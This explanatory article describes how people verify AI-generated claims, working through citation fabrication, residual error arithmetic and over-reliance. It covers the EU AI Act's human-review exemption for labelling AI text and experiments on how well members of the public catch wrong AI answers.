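# How people verify AI-generated claims before relying on them

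## What verification does that proofreading does not

Verifying an AI-generated claim means testing it against evidence from outside the AI system's own output, and being prepared to reject it. Most chatbots, research assistants and drafting tools run on language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. These tools produce answers, letters, reports and mathematical proofs that look finished, but that appearance is a poor guide to whether they are true, so the output is provisional until somebody has tested it.

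### Why fluent text can be false

Developers train a model to produce a plausible continuation of a text, which need not be true. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that when a model lacks the answer, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why a model that spells well can still get facts wrong. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that training would lead to factual errors of this sort even if every sentence in the training text were true. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, they expect a model that has completed only its first stage of training to get at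 least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training often fails to fix this because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

A sentence can be spelled perfectly and still give a wrong date. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the labor of producing a plausible scientific paper once worked as a rough filter on unreliable ones, and that AI has weakened this filter without reducing the labor of checking by a similar amount. AI systems that search the web or run code can test some of what they write, which removes some errors, but a reader cannot tell from the prose alone which sentences were tested.

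Anthropic warns in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that outputs may be materially inaccurate even if "they appear accurate because of their level of detail or specificity". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it. The news agency AP tells its journalists to treat anything from a generative AI tool as "unvetted source material".

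### Where proofreading stops

A claim is a statement in an AI system's output that can be true or false and that someone may act on. "This drug is safe in pregnancy" is a claim in this sense, while "Here is the summary you asked for" hardly counts as one. Verifying a claim means testing it against evidence independent of the output that contains it, and having the power to reject it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether its last answer was right, and gets a yes from the same model with no new source, has gained no independent evidence. A junior employee who spots a false figure in a report may have that evidence, but doesn't have the power to reject the figure if they cannot stop the report from going out.

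Standards bodies use "verification" in nearly the same way. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, reprints the international definition, in which a verifier confirms a claim "through the provision of objective evidence". In its standard for organizations that check claims professionally, ISO (2019) reserves "verification" for checking whether claims are truthfully stated and uses "validation" for checking whether claims about an intended future use are plausible. So nobody can yet verify an AI-written forecast that sales will double next year, but a checker can test the figures and assumptions that went into it.

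Proofreading corrects spelling, grammar, tone or layout without testing whether the claims are true. The University of Cambridge's *University Statement on Proofreading*, which covers students' written work, allows a proofreader to point out typing errors, inconsistent page numbers and minor faults in the format of references, but forbids them to "check or correct facts, data calculations, formulae or equations". Cambridge sets this limit because the student must remain the author, but the editorial trade sets a similar one. Hunter (2020), in *Proofreading or copyediting?*, a fact sheet for the Chartered Institute of Editing and Proofreading, makes proofreaders responsible for the formatting of references but not their accuracy. Hunter also excludes the accuracy of references from copyediting, the heavier editing done earlier.

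Proofreading and verification overlap somewhat. Hunter expects a copyeditor to query obvious factual inaccuracies, and Editors Canada asks proofreaders to query errors of fact too, using judgment about how far to go. This helps catch obvious mistakes, such as dating the Battle of Hastings to 1166. It helps much less with an AI system's errors, which tend to look like the correct sentences around them.

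### One sentence, checked two ways

Suppose a hospital manager wants to argue for rest breaks, asks a chatbot for evidence, and receives this sentence (the sentence, the paper and its authors are all inventions for the sake of the example):

> Night shift nurses who took a 20 minute nap made 34 percent fewer medication errors (Halvorsen and Pike, 2019), which shows that fatigue is the main cause of these errors in hospitals.

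A proofreader would hyphenate "night-shift" and "20-minute", and might change "percent" to "%" and "and" to "&" if the house style required it. These changes would make the sentence tidier but would not affect whether it is true.

A verifier starts by taking it apart, because it contains several claims that can fail separately:

1. Halvorsen and Pike published a work on this subject in 2019.
2. They compared the medication errors of night-shift nurses who took a 20-minute nap with those of nurses who did not.
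3. The nurses who napped made 34 percent fewer errors.
4. The naps caused the difference.
5. Fatigue is the main cause of medication errors in hospitals.

The fourth claim is never stated explicitly, but the fifth depends on it. Ma includes finding such unstated assumptions in verification, along with identifying the main claims, locating the evidence for each and checking that the evidence supports them. Splitting a text into small claims and testing each against a source is common practice in fact verification, according to *PremiseCheck* (2026). *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes automated checkers that skip this step, treating a statement with several parts as a single unit and accepting all of it on evidence for some of it. A hurried person can make the same mistake here by finding the paper, seeing that it concerns nurses and naps, and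 checking no further.

A verifier first needs to establish whether the paper exists. If it does not, the reference is a fabrication, often called a hallucination, which is a source, quotation or fact that an AI system has invented. *GhostCite* (2026) points out that references are easy to fabricate because they follow rigid templates that a model can easily imitate. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, describe references that have authors, a journal and a digital identifier but correspond to no real work, so they would all pass a format check. The researchers look up the identifier in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, search for the title there and in the index Semantic Scholar, and then compare the title, authors, year and venue with the closest records. Between "existing" and "fabricated" they keep a third label, "unresolved",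 because the record of a real paper may be incomplete and an invented paper may partly match an unrelated one. A verifier who searches for Halvorsen and Pike and finds nothing must often treat the reference as unresolved. The search does not prove that the paper never existed, but it leaves the second and third claims unsupported, which is reason enough to reject them.

Suppose instead that the paper turns up. The verifier opens it and finds in the table of results that the nurses who napped made 24 percent fewer errors, not 34 percent as the chatbot wrote. The verifier can catch this error only by comparing the sentence with the source, not by confirming that the source exists. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sort such errors into types. Some, like an altered number, a wrong name or a reversed finding, take little more than careful comparison to catch. Others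 require the verifier to understand both texts. A writer may stretch a narrow finding into a broad one (in one of their examples, a difficulty with analyzing Twitter posts becomes a difficulty with all online social media), or cite a source that supports half of the sentence and does not address the other half.

After correcting the figure to 24, the verifier still has to check the words "which shows that". The verifier reads how Halvorsen and Pike gathered their data and learns that the nurses chose whether to nap. Nurses on quiet wards would have had more time both to sleep and to measure out doses, so the naps may have had nothing to do with the result. Even if the naps accounted for the whole difference, about three quarters of the errors would still be unexplained. The conclusion is an unsupported inference, even though the source is genuine and the figure now matches it. Recognizing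 this takes someone who understands how such studies can mislead.

This is also when it is worth having another person or system challenge the claim by deliberately trying to show that it is wrong. A checker looking for support may stop after finding some, but a colleague told to argue that the naps made no difference has a reason to look for the quiet wards.

The last kind of error is omission, where the output leaves out something it should have said. Suppose Halvorsen and Pike also report that nurses answered alarms more slowly for a quarter of an hour after waking. The manager needs to know this before recommending naps on an intensive care unit, but checking the five claims won't reveal it, because none of them mentions alarms. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, names this difficulty in its title. To find an omission, the verifier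 has to work from the source back to the output and ask what someone making this decision would want to know. A list of common gaps helps. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025), a paper on misleading news, includes missing background, comparative data, consequences and points of view among its types. The verifier also has to search beyond the cited paper, for example to find out whether another team repeated the study and found no effect.

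After these checks, the manager might be left with a claim like "In one study, nurses who chose to nap for 20 minutes on a night shift made 24 percent fewer medication errors, but answered alarms more slowly just after waking. The study cannot show that the naps made the difference." This is a weaker argument for rest breaks, but the manager could defend it if challenged.

Correction means changing or withdrawing a claim found to be wrong, and telling those who may have relied on it. If the first version has already gone to the hospital's board, changing the file is not enough, because a board member who read the original will still believe that fatigue is the main cause unless told otherwise.

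A named person or body who signs off on an output accepts responsibility for it and any mistakes in it, as the manager does by putting a name to the memo. Someone can sign off without verifying anything. The UK Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) holds judges personally responsible for material produced in their name, and separately requires them to check the accuracy of anything an AI tool has given them before using it. The law partly determines how much checking a person must do before signing off, and the European Union has its own legal test for human review.

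### How many errors get through

No checker catches everything, and it is possible to work out what a given amount of checking buys. Let *e* be the share of claims in the output that are wrong. Let *d* be the detection rate, the share of wrong claims that the checker rejects or corrects, and let *f* be the share of right claims that the same checker rejects by mistake. The residual error rate is the share of accepted claims that are still wrong after checking:

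residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) / [*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line counts the wrong claims that slip through. The bottom line counts everything the checker accepts, wrong and right together.

Take 1,000 claims with *e* = 10%, *d* = 60% and *f* = 5%. A hundred of the claims are wrong; the checker rejects 60 of them and accepts 40. Nine hundred are right; the checker rejects 45 and accepts 855. That makes 895 accepted claims, 40 of them wrong, for a residual error rate of about 4.5%. The checking has cut the error rate by rather more than half. It has also cost 45 true claims, which make up over 40% of everything the checker threw out. (If somebody goes on to replace all 105 rejected claims with true ones, the rate falls a little further, to 40 in 1,000.)

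Changing one number at a time gives a feel for what matters:

| Wrong before checking (*e*) | Wrong claims rejected (*d*) | Right claims rejected (*f*) | Wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 30% | 60% | 5% | 15.3% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 10.0% |

The same checker, working equally well, leaves an error rate of under 1% in a good draft and 15% in a bad one. Diagnostic tests show the same effect. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that the more common a disease is, the less a negative result assures a patient that they don't have it, even though the test has not changed. A claim that passes a check is like a patient who tests negative. The bottom row of the table describes a checker who rejects right claims as readily as wrong ones. This checker seems strict but discards 60% of the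 material without changing the error rate.

This assumes that the checker looks at every claim. If the checker has time for only some and accepts the rest unread, both *d* and *f* shrink in proportion to the share checked. With the figures from the first example, checking one claim in eight at random lowers the error rate from 10% to about 9.4%.

People often use a spot check to decide whether to trust a whole document. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) calculate how much confidence a passed check justifies. In their example, a document has 40 claims, 2 of them false, and a reviewer picks 5 at random and judges each one perfectly. By their formula, the reviewer misses both false claims about 76% of the time. If the reviewer initially thought the document was equally likely to have no errors or two, finding none in the sample should raise the probability that it is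 clean only from 50% to about 57%. On the same assumptions, the number of checks needed for 80% confidence rises with length, from 5 in a 10-claim document to 40 in an 80-claim one.

These calculations simplify real checking. A single *d* averages over kinds of error that are not equally easy to catch. Someone who looks up every reference may find nearly all the fabricated ones but hardly any of the unsupported inferences. The formula also gives a wrong dose and a wrong page number the same weight. It excludes omissions, because they leave no claim to accept or reject, so a document with a residual error rate of zero can still mislead readers. Nobody knows *e* and *d* in advance. Someone has to measure them for a particular checker and kind of material by comparing the checker's verdicts with answers already known to be right.

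### Over-reliance

Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that it is a behavior, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A person who has little trust in a chatbot may still paste in its answer when short of time. In the formula, over-reliance is the share of wrong claims that the checker lets through, 1 − *d*, and the opposite failing, under-reliance, shows up in *f*. Automation researchers have long paired the two, which Parasuraman and Riley called misuse and disuse in 1997. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI* extends the term to accepting incomplete output and traces the usual cause to system designs that make errors hard to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues also argue that users can mistake stylistic polish for reliability. If they are right,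 proofreading an unverified AI draft may do some harm, because it removes the few flaws in the prose that could have made a reader stop and check.

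## The European Union's legal test for human review

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires organizations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They may omit the label if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This rule, in Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026. The same article requires labels on deepfakes, even if a human has reviewed them.

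The article does not explain how thorough the review must be. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gives much more detail in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (text dated 20 July 2026).

### Which texts need a label

The duty falls on the deployer, the Act's term for whoever uses the AI system in their work. If a reporter drafts an article with AI on a newspaper company's instructions, the deployer is the company, not the reporter. The duty also applies to a publisher outside the EU who foresees that people in the EU will read the text.

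The rule covers only text available to a fairly large and indefinite number of readers, with or without a paywall. The text must convey knowledge, opinions or facts, and its subject must matter to society at large, even if only locally. Politics, public services, health and consumer safety qualify. The European Commission's examples include an AI-generated summary of an article about a town council's decision, a listed company's report to investors, and a storm warning on a weather institute's social media profile. AI-generated text written before 2 August also needs a label if it is first published after that date.

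Much of what people rely on AI for falls outside this rule. It doesn't cover fantasy novels, a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it, or a consultant's advice to a client. It also doesn't cover documents that circulate within one organization, so the hospital manager's memo about naps would need neither a label nor a review under Article 50(4), even if it affected many nurses. Lawyers who file AI-written text in court have separate professional duties.

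### What counts as review

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the text's substance by one or more people who know the subject and can exercise professional judgment about it. They must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that an editor or editorial body actually controls the text and has the authority to approve, alter or reject it on substantive grounds, such as a false statement or an untrustworthy source.

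This is close to verification, but not quite the same. Only the definition of editorial control includes the authority to reject, and the law requires either review or control, not both. A freelance fact-checker who reports errors to an editor but cannot stop publication might therefore count as a human reviewer. The Commission also does not specify what a fact-checker must check against. Consulting the original documents would surely satisfy the test. It is less clear whether rereading the article with a good memory of the subject would. A fact-checker who does only that has little independent evidence for an unfamiliar figure.

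The checks that fail the test are defined more clearly. Spell-checking and grammatical correction fail because they concern only form. An editorial policy fails if nobody has applied it to the text. Automated review fails, and so does an editor's quick approval without any engagement with the substance. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system writes articles, another AI system reviews and edits them, and a human editor corrects the grammar before publication. The publisher is not exempt and has to label those articles, because no human examined their claims.

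The Commission also treats the exemption as void if an AI system makes a substantive change to a text after an editor has signed it off. Readers would otherwise get sentences that nobody has checked, and a rewrite can easily introduce errors. The guidelines do not make clear which changes count. One sentence covers any AI modification or reformulation after sign-off, but the next withdraws the exemption only for a "substantive" one. Using an AI tool to correct a comma probably does not affect the exemption, but using one to write a new headline may well end it.

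The law also requires editorial responsibility in addition to the review. Somebody, whether an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company, must hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including for the review itself. The Commission wants their identity and contact details to be public and easy to find, for example in a website's legal information or a print publication's colophon.

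### A council story, step by step

Suppose the *Ballycorrin Courier*, an invented local news site in Ireland, uses an AI tool to summarize the minutes of council meetings. The tool produces this:

> Ballycorrin council voted 14–9 on Monday to close the Mill Street library, which will save €240,000 a year.

According to the minutes, the council voted 14–9 to consult residents on closing the library. The estimated saving is €240,000 over three years. Residents have until 30 January to object.

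Article 50(4) applies to this summary because the company that owns the *Courier* chose to use the AI tool, anyone can read the site, and the future of a public library is a matter of local public interest.

If a sub-editor runs a spell-check, adds the date after "Monday" and publishes the summary, both errors remain and the company must label it. The company would have to label the summary even if it were accurate, because nobody examined its substance.

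The company might instead have a second AI system compare the summary with the minutes. That system could well catch and correct both errors. But if the sub-editor then checks only the grammar, the company must still label the summary, even if it is now accurate, because the legal test depends on whether a person checked the content, regardless of how many errors remain.

Now suppose the summary goes to the reporter who covers the council. The reporter checks it against the minutes, changes "close" to "consult residents on closing", corrects €240,000 to €80,000, and adds the missing deadline for objections. The summary has now had human review, because someone who knows the subject has examined its substance and checked the facts. If an editor with the authority to refuse the summary also considers the reporter's corrections before approving it, the summary has had editorial control too,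 though either one is enough.

The company accepts legal responsibility for what the *Courier* publishes, and its name and contact details are on the site. It may publish the summary without a label.

That evening an AI tool shortens the summary for the *Courier*'s phone app to "Council votes to close library, saving €80,000 a year", which brings back one of the errors the reporter had removed. The exemption doesn't cover this new version, so the company must label it or have somebody review it before it appears in the app.

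### How the test changed between May and July

The Commission had consulted on an earlier version in May 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* already ruled out spell-checking, and already contained the example of an AI reviewer followed by a human grammar check. Several other parts of the test are new or different in the July text:

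| | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's qualification | "relevant competence" | "relevant knowledge" |
| Fact-checking | Part of editorial control only | Also the minimum for human review |
| Automated review | Not on the list of failing checks | On the list |
| AI changes after sign-off | No rule | Substantive changes void the exemption |
| Public contact | A person or company | A person, company or function |
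| Media companies | Can use professional standards "where relevant and appropriate" | Can rely on their existing editorial processes |

The fact-checking minimum probably matters most. Under the draft, a reviewer who read an article closely and found it plausible could have claimed to have examined its substance. Such a reading would miss many of an AI system's errors.

The exclusion of automated review is easier to dispute. A program that compares every figure in an article with its source may catch more altered numbers than a tired editor, and the Commission cites no evidence on which detects more. But a program cannot hold legal responsibility for an article, and the test does not bar human reviewers from using one as an aid.

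The Commission also replaced one of its examples of text that needs a label unless somebody reviews it. The July text uses an article on a lifestyle website instead of the draft's academic paper with AI-altered passages on diet and disease. This makes it less clear how far the rule applies to research publishing.

### What publishers have to record

A publisher who leaves the label off may have to show a regulator that the review took place. One way to do so is to follow the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and which sets out what its signatories commit to. The Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026 and described it as voluntary in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

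To use the exemption, signatories other than established media companies commit to having a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. They must record the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and give an overview of the staff and procedures they devote to review. They must also publish contact details if these are not already public. They do not have to document the review of any individual text, but they may record how a text was reviewed or what part the AI system played in it.

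Earlier versions were stricter. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025), a law firm's summary of the first draft, describes logs that would have identified the human reviewer and the date of approval. The first draft also called for a reference to the final version of the text. The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) released in March, dropped the date and the reference and required only "minimal documentation" from signatories that their texts had undergone review. The June version explicitly exempted them from documenting individual reviews.

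Journalists' organizations had opposed the first draft. The Swedish Union of Journalists and the Norwegian Union of Journalists argued in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act*, a letter about the draft's documentation duties, that the law already makes editors responsible for what they publish and that press ethics bind them whatever tools they use. They said that requiring a newspaper to keep special records to use an exemption would give the state an indirect way to supervise editorial decisions, which they considered hard to reconcile with the constitutional protection of the press in Sweden and Norway. They proposed that regulators presume editorial control at media outlets that are already legally responsible for their content.

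This concern is reasonable, because a government that wanted to put pressure on a newsroom could use a log of who approved which story, and when. The unions also claim that existing press standards have already reduced the risk of harm significantly. That claim is weaker, because the letter contains no evidence of how well those standards catch an AI system's errors.

The unions got most of what they wanted. Under the final code, media companies that are already subject to editorial standards and to media regulation or self-regulation can use the exemption by applying their existing procedures. The European Commission takes the same position in the guidelines. This is slightly less than the presumption the unions asked for, because a newspaper still has to apply its procedures to the text in question, and it does not qualify if it publishes an AI-written story unread, however good its standards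 are.

But the concession makes the rule harder to enforce. A regulator would need the date of approval and the reference to the final version to establish whether an AI tool changed a story after sign-off. Without them, the *Courier* could truthfully describe its review policy and name its responsible editor, but the regulator would still not know whether anyone had read the version in the phone app.

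By 18 November 2026, 219 organizations had signed the part of the code that covers published text and deepfakes, according to the European Commission. They include the Lithuanian news publishers Delfi, 15min and Lrytas, as well as Lufthansa and the National Bank of Romania. The Commission has assessed the code as adequate, so regulators will focus on whether signatories follow it. Publishers who have not signed must show by other means that they comply with the law, and the guidelines suggest that they compare their own measures with the code's and explain any gaps.

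### What readers can infer from a missing label

The exemption removes the need for a label but does not certify that the text is accurate. Bontcheva and colleagues state that the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a European Commission web page that summarizes the rules, presents the duties as having the broader purpose of helping people "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI".

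A reader who tries to calibrate in this way has little to go on. An article without a label may be the work of a human, or of an AI system with a human reviewer. It may fall outside the rule, or its publisher may be breaking the law. And a label does not mean that an article is wrong, as the *Courier*'s machine-checked summary would have shown. Nor does Article 50(4) oblige anyone to check anything, since a publisher can comply by putting a label on thousands of AI-written articles that nobody has read. (Other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply to them.)

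The test describes a review process but sets no standard for its results. The guidelines do not specify how many claims a reviewer must check, how many wrong ones the reviewer should catch, or how many may remain. Suppose two publishers start with drafts in which 10% of the claims are wrong, and both publishers' reviewers reject 5% of the correct claims. If the first publisher's reviewers reject 90% of the wrong claims and the second's reject 30%, about 1.2% of the first publisher's accepted claims are still wrong, compared with 7.6% of the second's. Neither publisher needs a label if both had knowledgeable people check the facts in good faith. The exemption also does not require publishers to tell readers about errors found later, which newspapers handle under their own corrections policies.

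The test is still useful because it denies the exemption to publishers who only proofread, and it gives readers who find an error the name of someone to hold responsible. It is unclear whether the test reduces the number of false claims in print, because neither the guidelines nor the code includes data on detection rates.

### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a publisher could argue there that a lighter review satisfies Article 50(4), and might win. The guidelines also took effect later than the law they explain. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), a decision of 20 July, postponed formal adoption until all the translations were ready and made the guidelines applicable only from then. The download page,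 the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, lists them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages.

National authorities can fine a publisher up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a violation. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so if the *Courier*'s owner had a turnover of €2 million, it would face at most €60,000. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a violation. They can impose a smaller fine on a publisher that follows the code.

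No fine or order under Article 50(4) for unlabeled text is publicly known from the first four months, though an authority may have acted without publicity. Some countries were slow to prepare. Denmark had not yet named a national supervisor four days after the rule took effect, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. Until an authority or a court rules on a real article, publishers have only the Commission's examples as a guide to how much checking is enough.

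## Members of the public checking AI answers against a source

No editor reviews most chatbot answers, so the person who asked decides alone whether to check them, usually without the subject knowledge that the European Commission expects of a human reviewer. Surveys record how often people think they check answers, and experiments with planted errors measure how many wrong answers participants catch.

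### What people say they do

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). In one open question, they asked whether people checked the results they got from generative AI, and if so why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never.

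People meant different things by "checking". Only 25% described comparing the output with another source, such as a search engine, a website or the links in the answer itself. Some read the output for relevance, and others proofread it for grammar and tone. People answered in their own words, so some who compare sources may not have mentioned it. Even so, the 75% figure probably overstates how many people verify anything.

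Those who did not check mostly said that they used AI for unimportant things, that they trusted it, or that checking would waste the time they were trying to save. A few had checked at first and stopped once the answers seemed reliable.

Other surveys found less checking. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly. The results conflict less than they appear to, because someone who checks only sometimes could count as a checker in one survey and not in another. All of these figures are self-reported, and people may well remember being more careful than they were.

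### Why suspicion is a poor trigger

In the US survey, 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they knew. This saves effort, but Kelley and colleagues warn that people who wait until they are suspicious may skip checking when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot.

AI errors are often of that kind, and *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) concludes that citations can mask them too. People also tend to ask about things they don't know, so they have little to compare the answer with. When Ryser and colleagues questioned 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, 58% of those who had come across fabrications said they recognized them by the poor quality of the content. But people can only describe the errors they noticed. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

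Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are wrong and only 3 of those 10 look odd. A reader who checks all the odd-looking claims and no others, and makes no mistakes, will catch 3 of the 10 errors, a detection rate of 30%. Of the remaining 97 claims, 7 will still be wrong. This reader would catch more errors by checking more of the claims that look fine, not by checking more carefully.

Alternatively, people can decide in advance which kinds of claim to check, such as every dose, price and deadline, however plausible. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, distinguishes doubts prompted by how an answer looks from doubts prompted by its subject matter. Doubts prompted by subject matter seem more likely to help people catch plausible errors, but none of the 18 studies compared riskier subjects with safer ones, so the effect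 of such doubts is largely untested.

### An experiment with three kinds of help

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, tested how well people check AI answers when they have a source to check them against. They recruited 162 members of the US public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned them to three groups of 54.

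The material came from three news articles about threatened animals, including the capercaillie, a large grouse. A language model had filled in five fields for each article: the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threat to the animal, the main finding and the researchers' recommendations. Each participant had to judge the resulting 15 answers right or wrong.

All 15 of the model's original answers were right, so the researchers had the same model write plausible wrong versions and used these for about 30% of the answers that participants saw. For instance, the capercaillie article reports that feeding the birds' predators cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. In the wrong version, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%. The researchers edited the wrong answers to match the right ones in format and level of detail, so that participants could not easily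 pick them out by style.

Only one group could open and search the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked as sharing the most relevant words with the answer and its field. The last group saw a language model's explanation of why the answer was right or wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer (correct judgments only) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
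| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. With the AI explanation, people judged answers almost twice as fast as with the whole article and were right nearly as often, but they accepted too many answers. About 70% of the answers were right, so a perfect checker would have accepted about 70%, and the AI explanation group accepted far more.

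### How many wrong answers got through

Irons and colleagues do not state detection rates in their text, but their averages are enough to derive them. With *d* and *f* again standing for the shares of wrong and right answers that people reject, and 30% of the answers wrong:

accuracy = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7(1 − *f*) + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *f* and leaves 0.6*d* − 0.3, so

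*d* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6

For the whole article this gives (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%. The wrong answers that people accepted come to 0.3 × 26%, or about 8% of all answers. Dividing this by the 71.5% that they accepted gives a residual error rate of about 11%. The same steps give the other columns:

| Derived from the averages | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
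|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (*f*) | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were wrong | 11% | 9% | 21% |

These rates are approximate because the 30% share of wrong answers was an average. If a group's true share was 28% or 32%, its detection rate would shift by about two percentage points.

Irons and colleagues also chart each group's accuracy on just the wrong answers, and their statistical tests fit the derived rates. The AI explanation group did significantly worse than both the whole-article group, by 1.18 standard deviations, and the passages group, by 1.78. (The paper misprints the group's name beside the larger figure, but only the passages group fits.) The researchers do not report a test of the gap between 74% and 81%, so the results don't establish that passages beat the whole article.

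Overall accuracy doesn't show the difference because it counts both kinds of mistake alike. Out of 100 answers, the whole-article group made about 14 mistakes: it accepted 8 wrong answers and rejected 6 right ones. The passages group made 17 mistakes but accepted only 6 wrong answers, while the AI explanation group made 19 and accepted 18 wrong answers. Because most of the answers were right, even someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored about 70%, without catching any of the wrong ones.

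Which mistake matters more depends on what happens next. A person who rejects a right answer has to look again, but one who accepts a wrong answer may pass it on. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests dividing the time a faster method saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. The result is the longest that correcting each error can take before the method stops saving time overall. Compared with the passages, the AI explanation saved about 13 minutes per 100 answers and let through 12 more wrong ones, so it saves time only if each wrong answer takes less than about a minute to correct later. The passages group also rejected about ten more right answers, and if rechecking each of those took 46 seconds, the break-even point would rise to about 100 seconds, though few errors in a scientific dataset can be corrected that quickly.

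### Why the AI explanation misled people

The researchers used the same model to produce the answers and the explanations, and prompted it to justify each answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway, and they left those explanations in. Participants, however, had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct.

This group therefore had no independent evidence. Participants could reject an answer, but someone who doubted the 70% drop in predator sightings could not look it up and could judge only whether the explanation was convincing. The result is strong evidence against using a model's defense of its own output as a check. It is weaker evidence about AI checkers in general, since a model told to compare the answer neutrally with the article, or to argue both for and against it, might have helped more.

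People did not notice that they were doing worse. Their average confidence was 4.2 out of 5 with the AI explanation and 4.1 with the whole article. The AI explanation group also trusted the AI system that produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the whole article group and 4.3 for the passages group. Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, in which tools that gather information generally help people, while tools that also recommend a decision can make them worse at catching errors.

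Differences in accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. For the two simple fields, location and technology, accuracy barely differed between the groups. For the other three fields, which needed a list or a summary, the whole-article group was significantly more accurate than the AI explanation group. It also scored higher than the passages group, though that difference could be chance. People accepted these longer answers most often with the AI explanation and least often with the passages. The researchers speculate that people who could not find everything they needed in three paragraphs tended to reject the answer. This analysis was exploratory, but it makes sense that it is easier to check from three paragraphs where a study took place than whether a list of threats is complete.

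Irons and colleagues based their detection rates only on articles for which participants had opened the supporting material, and they replaced participants who skipped it too often. In ordinary use, readers don't have to open the source, so even the 74% rate is probably too high for the general public.

### Showing how uncertain the model is

Developers can also display the model's own uncertainty to encourage people to check the doubtful parts. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three such displays on 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions using a prepared AI response to each, and four of the responses were wrong. Participants could follow links in the response or search the web before choosing between two answers.

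One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole response, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Accuracy was 65.7% without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one. Shading the words raised agreement with the AI system from 67.4% to 73.0%. The diagram left agreement about the same, but people checked less. They clicked links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. One participant in the diagram group explained that the AI tool had already summarized "all key information".

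With no display, participants accepted 83% of the right responses and 52% of the wrong ones, which means they detected 48% of the wrong responses. About 38% of the responses they accepted were wrong. With the displays, detection ranged from 43% to 48%. These questions were much harder than finding a location in a news article, so the figures are weak evidence on whether the public checks better with an article than with a search engine.

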